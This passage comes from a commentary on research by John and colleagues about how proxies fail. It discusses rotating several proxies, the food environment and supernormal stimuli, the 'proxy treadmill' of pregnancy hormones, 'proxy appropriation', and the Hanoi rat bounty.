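Several commentators recommended using many proxies and changing them over time. John and colleagues agree that this can slow failure, because one proxy may make up for another's weakness. But if a regulator combines them into a single score, that score is itself a proxy. They cite reinforcement-learning research in which agents with several separate objectives did better in changing environments. They also suggest changing proxies slowly enough for people to improve on each one but too quickly for them to learn to game it, though they don't say how a regulator would find that speed.

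The remedies for supernormal stimuli and adversarial exploitation therefore differ less clearly from each other than from the remedies for a distribution shift that nobody caused. None of the experiments applied the same remedy to all three failures, so the table has to combine results from very different systems.

### How one failure leads to another

With food, the environment changed first. Cheap refined sugar and fat made many new foods possible. People then chose the ones they liked best, which were often unusually rich. Companies learned from what people bought and began to design and advertise more foods like those. Closing one company would not undo the earlier steps. Making sugar and fat scarce again would affect every later step, but it would also take away the cheap, reliable food supply that most people want.

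Exploitation can also come first and push the proxy to extreme values. In early pregnancy, the mother's body once used a hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos in primates and horses evolved to produce a similar hormone, which improved their chances of survival. Mothers then evolved to require more of it, and embryos to produce more, until the amounts became enormous. John and colleagues call this kind of arms race a "proxy treadmill".

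A failure at one level can also serve a goal at another. People who buy artificial sweeteners want sweetness to fail as a sign of calories, and their purchases lead companies to make and advertise more of them. John and colleagues call this "proxy appropriation", and apply the same term to companies that profit from addictive habits that don't serve their customers' goals.

In Hanoi, exploitation eventually changed the environment. Stopping the payments removed the reason to breed rats, but it also gave the breeders a reason to release the ones they had.
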